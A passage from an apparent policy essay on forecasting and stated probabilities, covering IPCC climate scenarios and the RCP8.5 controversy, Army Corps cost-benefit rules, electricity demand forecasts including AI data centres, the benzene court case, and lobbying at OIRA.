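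Two cases cannot show how often officials with stated odds do better. Investigators study decisions that went badly, so they seldom examine vague warnings that led to sensible responses. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, writes as a former official who supported the swine flu programme and was later accused of dithering over AIDS. He thinks the government may have acted too fast on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS. The British case does not test stated probabilities, because its most prominent figures were worst cases and projections of what would happen under a given policy. Neither government gave its leaders a probability that was published and updated as evidence arrived.

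Pandemics are also easier than AI in one respect. Flu officials could compare three earlier pandemics, though they did so badly, and could watch for the virus during the southern hemisphere's winter before their own began. Alexander's question works only if some observable stage comes between the warning and the disaster. For AI systems that help people build weapons, a test result might be that stage. Experts disagree about whether loss of control would have one.

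## Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have used scenarios without stated probabilities since 2000. Future warming depends largely on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which depends on population, wealth, technology and politics. Researchers therefore have to choose a path for emissions before they can run a climate model to 2100.

### Forty futures without a favourite

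In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios built around four storylines about the coming century. In the B1 storyline, countries grow more equal and move from heavy industry to services. In A1, economies grow very fast, and in a version called A1FI, they keep burning fossil fuels and the carbon dioxide in the air triples by 2100.

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. The writing team reasoned that scientists can predict some well-understood physical systems but know far too little about how societies develop to predict social change in the same way. It said there was no "best guess" or "business-as-usual" scenario and called all the scenario groups "equally sound". It chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for readers to treat as the most likely. It also warned that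 a result is not more likely just because more of the scenarios lead to it.

The decision not to assign probabilities also had a political background. Critics had accused the panel's 1992 scenarios of favouring countries that were already rich, and in 1996 governments asked for a new set. Many of the new scenarios show poor countries catching up faster. Calling that unlikely would probably have reopened the dispute, though this is an inference from the order of events. Governments had also told the team to leave out any new climate policy. The team chose to leave out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios as well, which was already a rough judgement of likelihood.

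### The argument over odds

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected to scenarios without probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), he argued that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. He made the case more fully in *Climate Change* (2006). The IPCC projected about 1.5°C to 6°C of warming above 1990 levels by 2100, a range he thought ran from significant change to catastrophe. A politician weighing climate change against housing or clean water needs to know which end is more likely. If scientists don't say, Schneider argued, politicians will guess what they think the experts think. He asked opponents why nobody made it a priority to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid, and answered that people know the odds, about one in 100 million a year.

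Users soon supplied their own odds. By July 2001, climate scientists who wanted a probability range for future warming had treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely because the panel had not ranked them. Each storyline's weight therefore depended on how many scenarios modellers had happened to write for it, a mistake the writing team had warned against.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, answered Schneider in *Nature* in July 2001 with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, and nobody can repeat a century of human choices. Assigning probabilities to those choices would be misleading, they thought, because it would present experts' opinions as measurements.

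Schneider's own evidence gives them some support. At every speech he asked the audience whether the egalitarian B1 was more probable than A1FI. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen thought so, and he suspected that IPCC members did not want to admit that the future they disliked was the likelier one. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that A1FI would bring 4.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with the late nineteenth century, and that the policies of 2025 would bring 2.9°C if governments kept them. The IPCC's 2007 report put B1 at about 2.3°C, so projected warming now looks closer to the scenario that almost nobody in Schneider's audiences chose. The reasons are cheap renewable energy and climate policy, not equality, so the audiences may still have been right about human nature, but a consensus probability from 2001 could easily have been wrong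 about emissions.

### Why one probability is not enough

Another problem with forecasting human choices is that people may change them after hearing the forecast. Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider this problem largely intractable in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* A US government review, *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), explains what the problem means for different users.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that governments do nothing more to cut emissions. If they do nothing more, there is a 10% chance that emissions reach some very high level, and otherwise there is no chance. The overall chance of very high emissions is then 4%. A town planning a sea wall should use the 4%, because the town has almost no effect on the world's emissions. Governments deciding together whether to cut emissions should use the 10%, because they need to know what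 happens if they don't. If they do nothing because 4% seems too small to worry about, they raise the chance to 10%. The review calls this kind of reasoning contradictory, because it supports a decision by assuming the opposite one.

Two conditional probabilities can therefore serve both users, which a single probability can't. Dessai and Hulme also thought conditional probabilities could be combined with scenarios. Their suggestion deals with the circularity, although someone still has to estimate the 10%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same problem about p(doom).

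In 2004 Robert Lempert and his co-authors, who came from both sides of the dispute, tried to make it unnecessary. Nakicenovic was one of them, and another, Michael Schlesinger, had published a probability distribution for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The group accepted probabilities for physical quantities of that kind. For emissions, they preferred to test policies against many futures, as robust decision-making does, and to state only the few probabilities on which the choice of policy depended. As an example, they cited a study that calculated how likely severe climate damage and a highly variable climate would have to be before a government should switch from one near-term plan for cutting emissions to another.

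Their approach leaves users to judge the probabilities but shows them which ones matter. It also needs analysts and a definite decision to analyse, which is probably why it did not replace simply picking a scenario. A researcher who wants to estimate harvests in 2090 has no policy to test and just needs a temperature. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, complains in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (2014) that people often invoke deep uncertainty, the idea behind the approach, to prevent anyone from quantifying the uncertainty.

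### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate modellers adopted four new "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs). In the highest, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, its designers wanted it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. This percentile was its rank among the scenarios researchers had chosen to write, and did not mean it had a 10% chance of happening. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that RCP8.5 would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

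RCP8.5 seemed possible at the time. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading designer of scenarios, says that RCP8.5 was always a low-probability, high-risk case. But some research papers called it "business as usual", so readers could think 4.3°C was the warming to expect if governments did nothing. In 2000 the IPCC had warned that none of an earlier set of scenarios was "business as usual", but this evidently did not stop researchers from using the label.

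People on both sides of American climate politics accept that RCP8.5 was mislabelled. Hausfather called the criticism reasonable in a Washington Post interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible.'* (2026). The Trump administration said in a 2025 report that heavy use of RCP8.5 had created "a bias towards alarm" in research on climate impacts.

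It is harder to say who gained from it:

- Modellers had a technical reason to like RCP8.5. When scenarios differ little, modellers need many runs to separate the effect of emissions from natural variation, so an extreme scenario gives a clear signal for less computing. They could also use it to study dangers that appear only at high temperatures.
- Campaigners and journalists got more frightening numbers. The record shows that the label spread, but that isn't evidence that campaigners spread it knowingly or that it won them any law.
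- Consultants could sell advice about larger risks. McKinsey used RCP8.5 in a January 2020 report on climate risk, and explained that it wanted to show the physical danger if the world did not cut emissions further. This documents the use and a respectable reason for it. That consultants preferred the scenario because it was good for business is only a suspicion.
- Fossil fuel companies could have pointed to a future of ever-growing coal use as proof that the world needed their product, but the better-documented benefit came later, when opponents of climate policy used the scenario to attack the science.

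### The critics and their critics

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi wrote that RCP8.5 would require a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and called such scenarios "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in Nature that RCP8.5 was becoming more implausible every year. They also repeated Schneider's argument and asked experts to put probabilities on emissions scenarios.

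Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020). They agreed that the IPCC should say RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios, but objected to a single set of best-estimate probabilities, which could give officials a false sense of certainty and lead to costly changes if the world took an unexpected path. They gave the example of flood defences, which take many years to build and may last more than 50, while sea-level rise after 2050 is very uncertain. A town can start with short-term measures and decide in advance which signals would lead it to build higher.

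Other scientists defended keeping a very high scenario because warming itself releases more carbon dioxide and methane, so moderate human emissions could have larger effects than modellers expected. That argument supports studying a very warm world, but not calling RCP8.5 the expected path.

Researchers had openly criticised the scenario for years before politicians paid it much attention. Its designers had never published an estimate of its likelihood, so critics could not cite one to settle the dispute. "Low-probability" could mean 10% or 0.1%, and a researcher who wanted to keep using the scenario could always say that it was unlikely but possible.

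### From a scientific dispute to an executive order

In 2018 the White House dismissed a climate assessment by 13 federal agencies partly because it included the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. The press secretary called it "the most extreme version" and said it was not based on facts, although scientists had regularly presented it beside milder scenarios. Project 2025, a programme for a second Trump term published in 2023 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" of this kind.

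In May 2025, President Trump's executive order on "gold standard science" cited RCP8.5 as an example of agencies using scientific information misleadingly, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Scientists had indeed given that warning, which shows how a dispute within a field can supply arguments to people who want much less done about climate change. The order also tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent, but it gives no number for "highly unlikely". An official appointed by the President can therefore exclude a scenario by calling it highly unlikely, and the scenario's designers have no published probability with which to contest that.

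In April 2026 the scenario designers dropped the highest emissions levels from their scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge that such levels "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and admit that plausibility is subjective. They have therefore implicitly forecast that the chance of emissions on the scale of RCP8.5 is negligible, but they decline to give probabilities or say how small "negligible" is.

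They also expect people to consider the most extreme of their seven new scenarios less likely than those in the middle, which is more guidance than the 2000 team gave. In the new "high" scenario, emissions are as high as they judge plausible if governments roll back current climate policies. Hausfather estimates that this scenario would produce about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of the direct successor of RCP8.5 and bring 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C.

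On 16 May 2026 Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had just admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC made no such admission and does not produce the scenarios. Hausfather is a party to this dispute because he co-wrote both the 2020 criticism and the factcheck, but the IPCC also said publicly that it did not own the scenarios. Trump did not mention that the scenario designers had also dropped the most hopeful futures, because limiting warming to 1.5°C without first overshooting it is no longer plausible. Several news outlets, many of them controlled by Rupert Murdoch, repeated his claim.

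Opponents of climate policy gained a good argument and a presidential slogan, but it is much less clear whether this changed any decision. Trump had called global warming a hoax, so he hardly needed RCP8.5 to oppose climate policy. The argument may matter more to judges or undecided legislators, who need reasons, but we lack evidence of that.

The scenario designers kept their influence over the agenda throughout. Climate models take so much computing time that modellers can use only a handful of scenarios, so the people who write them decide which futures thousands of later studies will describe. For the new set, the designers consulted an advisory group of more than 80 people and held public reviews, which spread the influence more widely, though mostly among researchers and officials who already use the scenarios.

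### Would stated odds have prevented the misuse?

Giving the scenario a numerical probability would probably have helped most with researchers. An author who had to write "a scenario with a 3% chance, even without climate policy" could not easily have called it business as usual, and reviewers would have noticed the contradiction. The number is less likely to have changed how politicians and journalists described the scenario. In the climate study that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers often misread likelihoods even when the figures appeared next to the words.

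Published odds would also have shown how the outlook changed. Hausfather estimates that progress in cutting emissions accounts for only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and the path of current policy. The rest exists because the worst case was never likely. If the designers had published a probability in 2011 and revised it every few years, readers could have seen it fall as renewable energy became cheaper. Instead, they saw a famous scenario disappear in a single paper, which made it easier for Trump to present a gradual change as a confession.

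However, the early figure might have been embarrassingly high. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new set, says RCP8.5 was not an implausible future in 2010. Once emissions slowed, opponents could have called any large number an exaggeration. The forecasters could have replied that their forecast assumed governments would do nothing, but nobody can check such a forecast if governments do act.

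Several researchers have tried to supply the missing probabilities. Webster (2002) describes emissions scenarios with known probabilities, based on projections of human activity over a century. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti asked experts to compare ranges of future emissions in pairs for *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019). The experts disagreed widely but did not think the ranges equally likely. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite three more projections, from 2021 and 2022, and call such work valuable, but they decline to adopt it because it depends on methods and subjective judgements that much of the field does not share.

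The US Environmental Protection Agency used probabilistic projections published by Kevin Rennert and colleagues in its 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which it put at about $190. In January 2025 President Trump, who opposed the estimate's use, ordered the agency to consider removing the calculation from federal decisions. The published probabilities did not prevent that order, but they let critics challenge specific assumptions, such as population growth or the value placed on future harm, whereas the argument about RCP8.5 was mostly about what a label had implied.

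Anyone estimating the chance of extreme warming still has to decide how likely each emissions path is. Hausfather's range for the high scenario implies about a 5% chance of more than 4.4°C by 2100 if emissions follow that path. If a planner gives the path a 10% chance, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 0.05 points at a 1% chance. The scenario designers have left the choice of probability to the research community.

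The medium scenario in the new set could become the next "business as usual". It extends the policies of 2025, and the designers warn readers not to treat it as the most likely scenario. But van Vuuren has told reporters that the world is on course for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming, a range that includes the medium scenario's 2.9°C.

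## Do official numbers restrain lobbies? Dams, electricity and benzene

No law required climate scientists to publish odds, so they could decline to. In other fields, American law has long required estimates before the government pays for a dam, lets a utility charge customers for a power station or limits a poisonous chemical. Defenders of forecasts expect such requirements to restrain organised interests. These fields are a fair test of that expectation because the people who wanted the dams, power stations and lenient limits had money and knew how to lobby. They are only analogies for AI policy, although AI companies now account for much of the expected growth in electricity demand.

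### Why army engineers began to calculate

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and waterways for the federal government. Members of Congress want its projects in their districts, because local people get most of the benefit and taxpayers everywhere share the cost. An article on flood control from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that in 1935 members put numerous projects that the Corps had never considered into a single bill, and Congress abandoned the bill in the controversy that followed. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then restricted federal help to projects whose benefits exceeded their estimated costs. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes the historian Theodore Porter, who called the act an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

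Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when powerful people distrust them. Early in the twentieth century, most people accepted the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* says this changed around 1940, when utility companies and railways began to challenge the numbers. The Corps was also feuding with other federal agencies, above all the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies first tried to negotiate a common method. When that failed, they turned to economic theory to justify the makeshift techniques they already used. Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) notes that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists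 took it up.

Officials and experts whom people trust can avoid all this. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England persuaded the government not to impose standard accounting methods on insurance firms, despite some serious scandals. They said that the public should rely on their skill and that too much openness would cause needless alarm. The doctors who refused to give President Ford a probability of swine flu viewed their own judgement in much the same way.

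If Porter is right, a lack of official numbers may mean that nobody has been strong enough to demand them. Those who do demand them need not be acting in the public interest. Railways opposed waterways because barges took their freight, and utilities opposed federal power dams for similar reasons. Their attacks still forced the Corps to explain its methods, which anyone could then examine.

The new methods left plenty of room for judgement. Resources for the Future's *Waterway Criteria* explains that the Corps calculated a waterway's benefit by multiplying the tonnage it expected barges to carry by the saving on each ton. Congress required benefits to at least equal costs. Suppose a canal costs $18 million a year, and engineers expect it to carry 10 million tons a year at a saving of $2 a ton. The benefit is $20 million a year, so the canal passes. If the traffic forecast is 15% too high,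 the true benefit is about $17.4 million and the canal should have failed, but nobody will know until barges have used it for some years. Everyone who wanted a canal therefore knew to argue about the traffic forecast. The Corps recognised that its procedures had built-in biases and started to overhaul them in 1960.

### Favours and good projects

Political scientists had often shown that the districts of influential members of Congress received more projects. That doesn't prove favouritism, because those districts might also have had the best sites for dams. Hird (1991) tried to separate the two explanations in *The Political Economy of Pork*. He modelled which projects an efficient or fair process would have chosen without any influence from congressional committees, then compared the results with three institutions' recommendations for a set of proposed Corps projects.

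Hird found that members of Congress did win projects through influence, at significant cost to the country, but that efficiency and fairness also played prominent roles in the decisions and cost-benefit analysis improved the choice of projects. The guidelines were also useful to the Corps, so it had its own reasons to keep them. Because all these projects came from one agency with one set of rules, the study is better evidence of how strong and weak projects fared than of what Congress would have done without analysis. Del Rossi (1995), in *The Politics and Economics of Pork Barrel Spending*, studied the Corps's yearly spending on water projects from 1865 to 1988. She found that economic conditions had an important effect on the total, along with signs of control by majority parties.

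In 1944 the Army Corps of Engineers calculated that the costs of dams in the upper basin of the Chehalis River, in Washington State, would be 153% of the benefits. Local governments petitioned for another look in 1966, and the Corps found no new site with a benefit-cost ratio above 0.4. It built no dams, although the towns flooded repeatedly and local leaders kept asking for help. The Corps depends on construction for its work, so these refusals are fairly strong evidence that the ratio was a real constraint.

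After a flood closed the main motorway between Seattle and Portland for days in 2007, local governments set up a flood authority, which paid for its own study. The study put the benefits of two dams at about twice their costs. The Cato article points out that these benefits included $300 million saved by not having to raise the motorway, though it was unclear that anyone would have raised it. Without that $300 million, the dams would have cost more than they were worth. For the next study, the authority agreed to pay the consultants $250,000 at first and the rest of a $480,000 budget only if they found no "fatal flaws", and they found none.

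Advisers to the flood authority wrote the Cato article. They call the case typical and conclude that such studies tend to produce the results their funders want. But a critic of the dams could point to one line worth $300 million, which would not have existed if the supporters had said only that the dams would be "highly beneficial".

### The electricity forecasts of the 1970s

From 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities had formed after the 1965 blackouts, published yearly forecasts of electricity demand. The forecasts proved too high, and the utilities lowered the projected growth rate every year (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989, *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*). On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan above the line of actual demand.

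Some utility forecasters in the late 1970s expected electricity demand to grow by about 6% a year over the next decade, according to NREL, an American energy laboratory. Sales grew by about 2.6% a year in the 1980s. Over ten years, those rates compound to 79% and 29%, so a utility that trusted the forecast would have planned for almost 40% more demand than it got. A big power station could take ten years to build, so utilities had committed much of the money before the error was obvious.

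The forecasters had some excuse. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors to an unanticipated economic slowdown and to electricity prices that either stayed high when utilities had expected them to fall or reduced demand more than expected. But the utilities kept forecasting too high even after three or four years of lowering their forecasts, by which time a sensible person might have corrected for the error.

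Customers, investors and lenders all paid. Utilities cancelled dozens of nuclear reactors. State regulators let them recover part of the cost through higher bills and made shareholders absorb some of the rest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Northwest, started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in U.S. history. Its customers still had to pay for two of the reactors it never finished.

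A utility can also profit from a high forecast. Regulators usually let a private utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on what it has invested. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that if this return is higher than what the utility pays investors for their money, it gains by building more than it needs. *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts*, a later article from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a campaign group, applies this to a $3.2 billion plan for gas-fired power stations. The institute calculates that, at a return of nearly 10%, an unnecessary plan of that size could bring the utilities $320 million in extra profit. That overstates the incentive, because investors would have earned something elsewhere. If they could have earned 8%, the gain from building would be about $64 million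 a year, which is still a good reason to prefer the higher of two plausible forecasts. The institute also cites a survey by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, in which utilities forecast peak demand 12% too high on average over ten years.

The profit motive cannot be the whole explanation, since the Washington system had no shareholders and its forecasts were among the worst. Planners also fear blackouts more than spare capacity, because voters notice blackouts. NERC later made the opposite mistake. Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reports that NERC admitted it had substantially underestimated demand and was changing its methods. At the time, NERC projected growth of 1.9% a year for the next decade, while some companies that built power stations to sell electricity on the open market expected 3% or more for several years.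 Those companies also had an interest in high figures.

Publishing a yearly forecast did not stop utilities from overbuilding. It did let regulators later compare a utility's predictions with what happened and decide whether the utility had been careless. The forecasts restrained utilities mainly once regulators were willing to make shareholders pay for mistakes.

### Data centres and phantom demand

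After nearly two decades of slow growth, American utilities again expect electricity demand to rise quickly, mostly because of data centres for AI. By 2024 NERC had almost doubled its projection of yearly growth, from about 0.6% to 1.1%. In late 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies added up the utilities' forecasts and found that they expected peak demand to rise by about 166 gigawatts, or roughly a fifth, in five years. Data centres accounted for about 90 gigawatts of this, but market analysts who studied the data-centre industry directly expected them to add about 65.

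The gap exists partly because developers ask several utilities for power at once. If a developer wants one 500-megawatt campus and asks five utilities to supply it, the utilities receive requests for 2,500 megawatts. Each utility sees a genuine request from a real company, and only someone who compares the five lists will notice that four of the campuses will never be built. Some requests come from speculators who have no customer and hope to sell a site with a place in the queue. Making a request used to cost very little in most of the country.

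Grid operators and regulators responded in 2025 by discounting the requests or making them more expensive. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, received figures from its utilities that implied a peak of about 218 gigawatts by 2031, when its highest recorded peak was 85.5. ERCOT found that existing data centres used about half the power they had asked for, so it counted new ones at 49.8% of their requests and assumed that they would arrive six months late. These and other adjustments lowered the forecast to about 145 gigawatts. ERCOT could do this only because it had a record of earlier requests and their outcomes, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

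Texas legislators then passed a law that makes the largest new customers pay at least $100,000 for a preliminary study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Ohio's regulators went further in July 2025, when they allowed the utility AEP Ohio to require new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Once developers had to pay for overstating their needs, the requests in AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

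Georgia is a less encouraging case, because the state's largest utility got most of what it wanted despite an official rival forecast. The utility, Georgia Power, asked for permission to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity, mainly for data centres. Staff experts at the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, argued that much of the demand was speculative and that customers might have to pay for unnecessary plants. The staff later reached a settlement with the company, and in December 2025 the commissioners approved the plan. Voters had replaced two of the five commissioners the month before, in an election largely about electricity bills, but the new members had not yet taken office.

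It is too early to know whether Georgia's staff were right. AI companies' spending has repeatedly exceeded what outsiders expected, and electricity shortages raise prices for everyone in a region. The largest AI developers have an advantage whichever forecast proves accurate, because they know their own building plans and neither the utility nor the regulator does.

### Benzene

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted an existing industrial standard that limited benzene in the air to 10 parts per million over a working day. In 1977 government researchers reported that seven of 748 workers who had used benzene to make a rubberised food wrap at two Ohio factories had died of leukaemia. They would normally have expected 1.4 deaths. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene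 keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023) reports that OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 part per million. An appeals court blocked it, and in February 1978 OSHA issued a permanent rule with the same limit.

OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent. Its policy for any substance that causes cancer was to assume that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness used published studies to draw a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the rate of disease, and calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA said that nobody could draw such a curve from the available data, but still concluded that the benefits were likely to be "appreciable". It estimated that the rule would cost employers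 $266 million for equipment, plus up to $205 million in the first year and $34 million a year after that.

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing the main opinion for himself and two others, said OSHA had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. He said this was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes is. According to the Court's summary, Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk but also wanted the costs to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally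 left the choice of limit to the agency.

OSHA might have met Stevens's test with its opponents' own estimate of two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is about 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, or about one in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years. Stevens had said a reasonable person might well call twice that risk significant. The estimate is also an average that includes many workers who breathed much less benzene than the limit allowed, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. The risk looks much larger as a lifetime figure than as two deaths every six years, but OSHA could not make that point because it had refused to argue in numbers.

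The industry's estimate helped it much more on the question of cost. If the rule prevented one death every three years, the running costs alone came to about $100 million for each life saved, and the rule would probably have failed Powell's test. The other justices did not have to decide whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the Court ruled that OSHA need not do so for toxic substances.

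OSHA's opponents had also corrected a mistake in its evidence. According to the 1977 report, exposures in the two Ohio factories had generally been between zero and 15 parts per million. It relied on a 1946 document that described the air in one of them as "safe", but the researchers later admitted that in 1946 "safe" meant anything up to 100 parts per million. At the other factory, where five of the seven victims had worked, inspectors in 1948 had measured well over 100. OSHA had to give up its claim that benzene had been shown to cause leukaemia below 25 parts per million. The remaining evidence for low exposures was a study by Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers when 0.2 were expected. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 900 times. But the three men had probably also worked with other dangerous chemicals, and Dow's researchers did not think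 the study proved anything about benzene.

### What the delay cost

OSHA issued the 1-part limit again in 1987, with a risk estimate. It took effect on 10 December, almost ten years after the first permanent rule (OSHA, *Benzene*, 1987). *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, reports that this time the limit stood. OSHA now predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 part per million, 20 times the lifetime risk implied by the industry's figure for workers at the old, higher exposures. OSHA kept the limit at 1 because it did not think industry could go lower.

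Researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine estimated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay* that benzene exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because they used three studies of workers that gave quite different estimates of the risk. They concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of danger even when it is incomplete, and should be wary of simple cost-benefit arguments.

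The case also suggests that OSHA might have saved the rule by publishing a rough range of estimates. The scientists who could have told the Court that the industry's estimate was too low by a factor of 20 or more had incomplete data in 1978, but they had enough to draw some curve, since the industry's witness had drawn one. OSHA then took seven years after the judgment to issue a new rule, and the Court is not to blame for all of that delay.

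The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a group that litigates on behalf of business, calls the decision a landmark victory for supporters of quantitative risk assessment and says that OSHA fervently resisted the requirement. Industry won in the short run, but OSHA eventually gained a finding, made in 1987, that has supported the limit ever since. OSHA's *Benzene* (2025), a proposal to simplify the rules on respirators, relies on that finding instead of assessing the risk again. The agency can therefore use the finding to loosen parts of the rule as well as to defend it, although it expects this proposal to save employers only about $10,000 a year.

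### Lobbying the White House reviewers

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the President's Office of Management and Budget, reviews an important regulation before an American agency can issue it. Its staff check the agency's estimates of costs and benefits and whether the rule fits the President's priorities. Anyone can ask to meet them during the review. In the 1980s critics complained that companies used these meetings to weaken rules in private. Since 1993 an order by President Clinton has required OIRA to keep a public log of the meetings.

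Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used the log to test the complaint. They collected 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied on only 126 of them. For those 126, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text the agency submitted with the text it published. On average, 18% of the text changed, and half of the rules changed by less than 11%.

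Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when more groups lobbied, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra group. Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further change of about 2.3 points. They found no reliable effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups, and people often cite this as proof that OIRA listens only to business.

Their figures are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The estimated effect of a meeting with public interest groups alone was 5.0 points, about twice the effect for industry, but such meetings were so rare that the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 11 points. The study therefore shows that public interest groups were seldom the only ones to meet with OIRA, but not how much they would have achieved if they had been. It also measured how much of the text changed,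 not whether the changes made a rule stricter or weaker. Haeder and Yackee stress that they found an association, which may not be causal. A controversial rule might both attract lobbyists and need more rewriting.

Agencies must do a formal cost-benefit analysis for "economically significant" rules, usually those with effects of $100 million a year or more. If the analysis protected rules from lobbyists, one would expect OIRA to change these rules less than other lobbied rules. In the same study, OIRA changed them by about 4 or 5 points more, a difference too uncertain to count as an effect in either direction. The result gives no sign that the analysis protected rules, but it doesn't show that the analysis was useless, because large rules are also the ones that companies fight hardest. About half of the lobbied rules had no formal analysis.

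It is clearer who attends. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), Haeder and Yackee count nearly 800 meetings on 315 proposed rules in the same years. Industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of the attendance. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stricter regulation, puts industry at 65% and public interest groups at 12% in its own count. It also found that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change. Olson's theory of lobbying predicts this imbalance in attendance.

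Haeder and Yackee later found that OIRA interfered more with rules from left-leaning agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, than with those from moderate or conservative ones, under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. This might be because of pressure from business, or because left-leaning agencies write more rules that are expensive for companies. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* notes that Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under Obama, denies that the meetings influence its decisions, but that lobbyists evidently think the meetings are worth their time.

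The Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) brought historically independent agencies into the system by requiring them to submit their rules for review from April 2025. Lobbyists therefore have one more chance to change rules that the White House did not previously review.

### When the numbers worked

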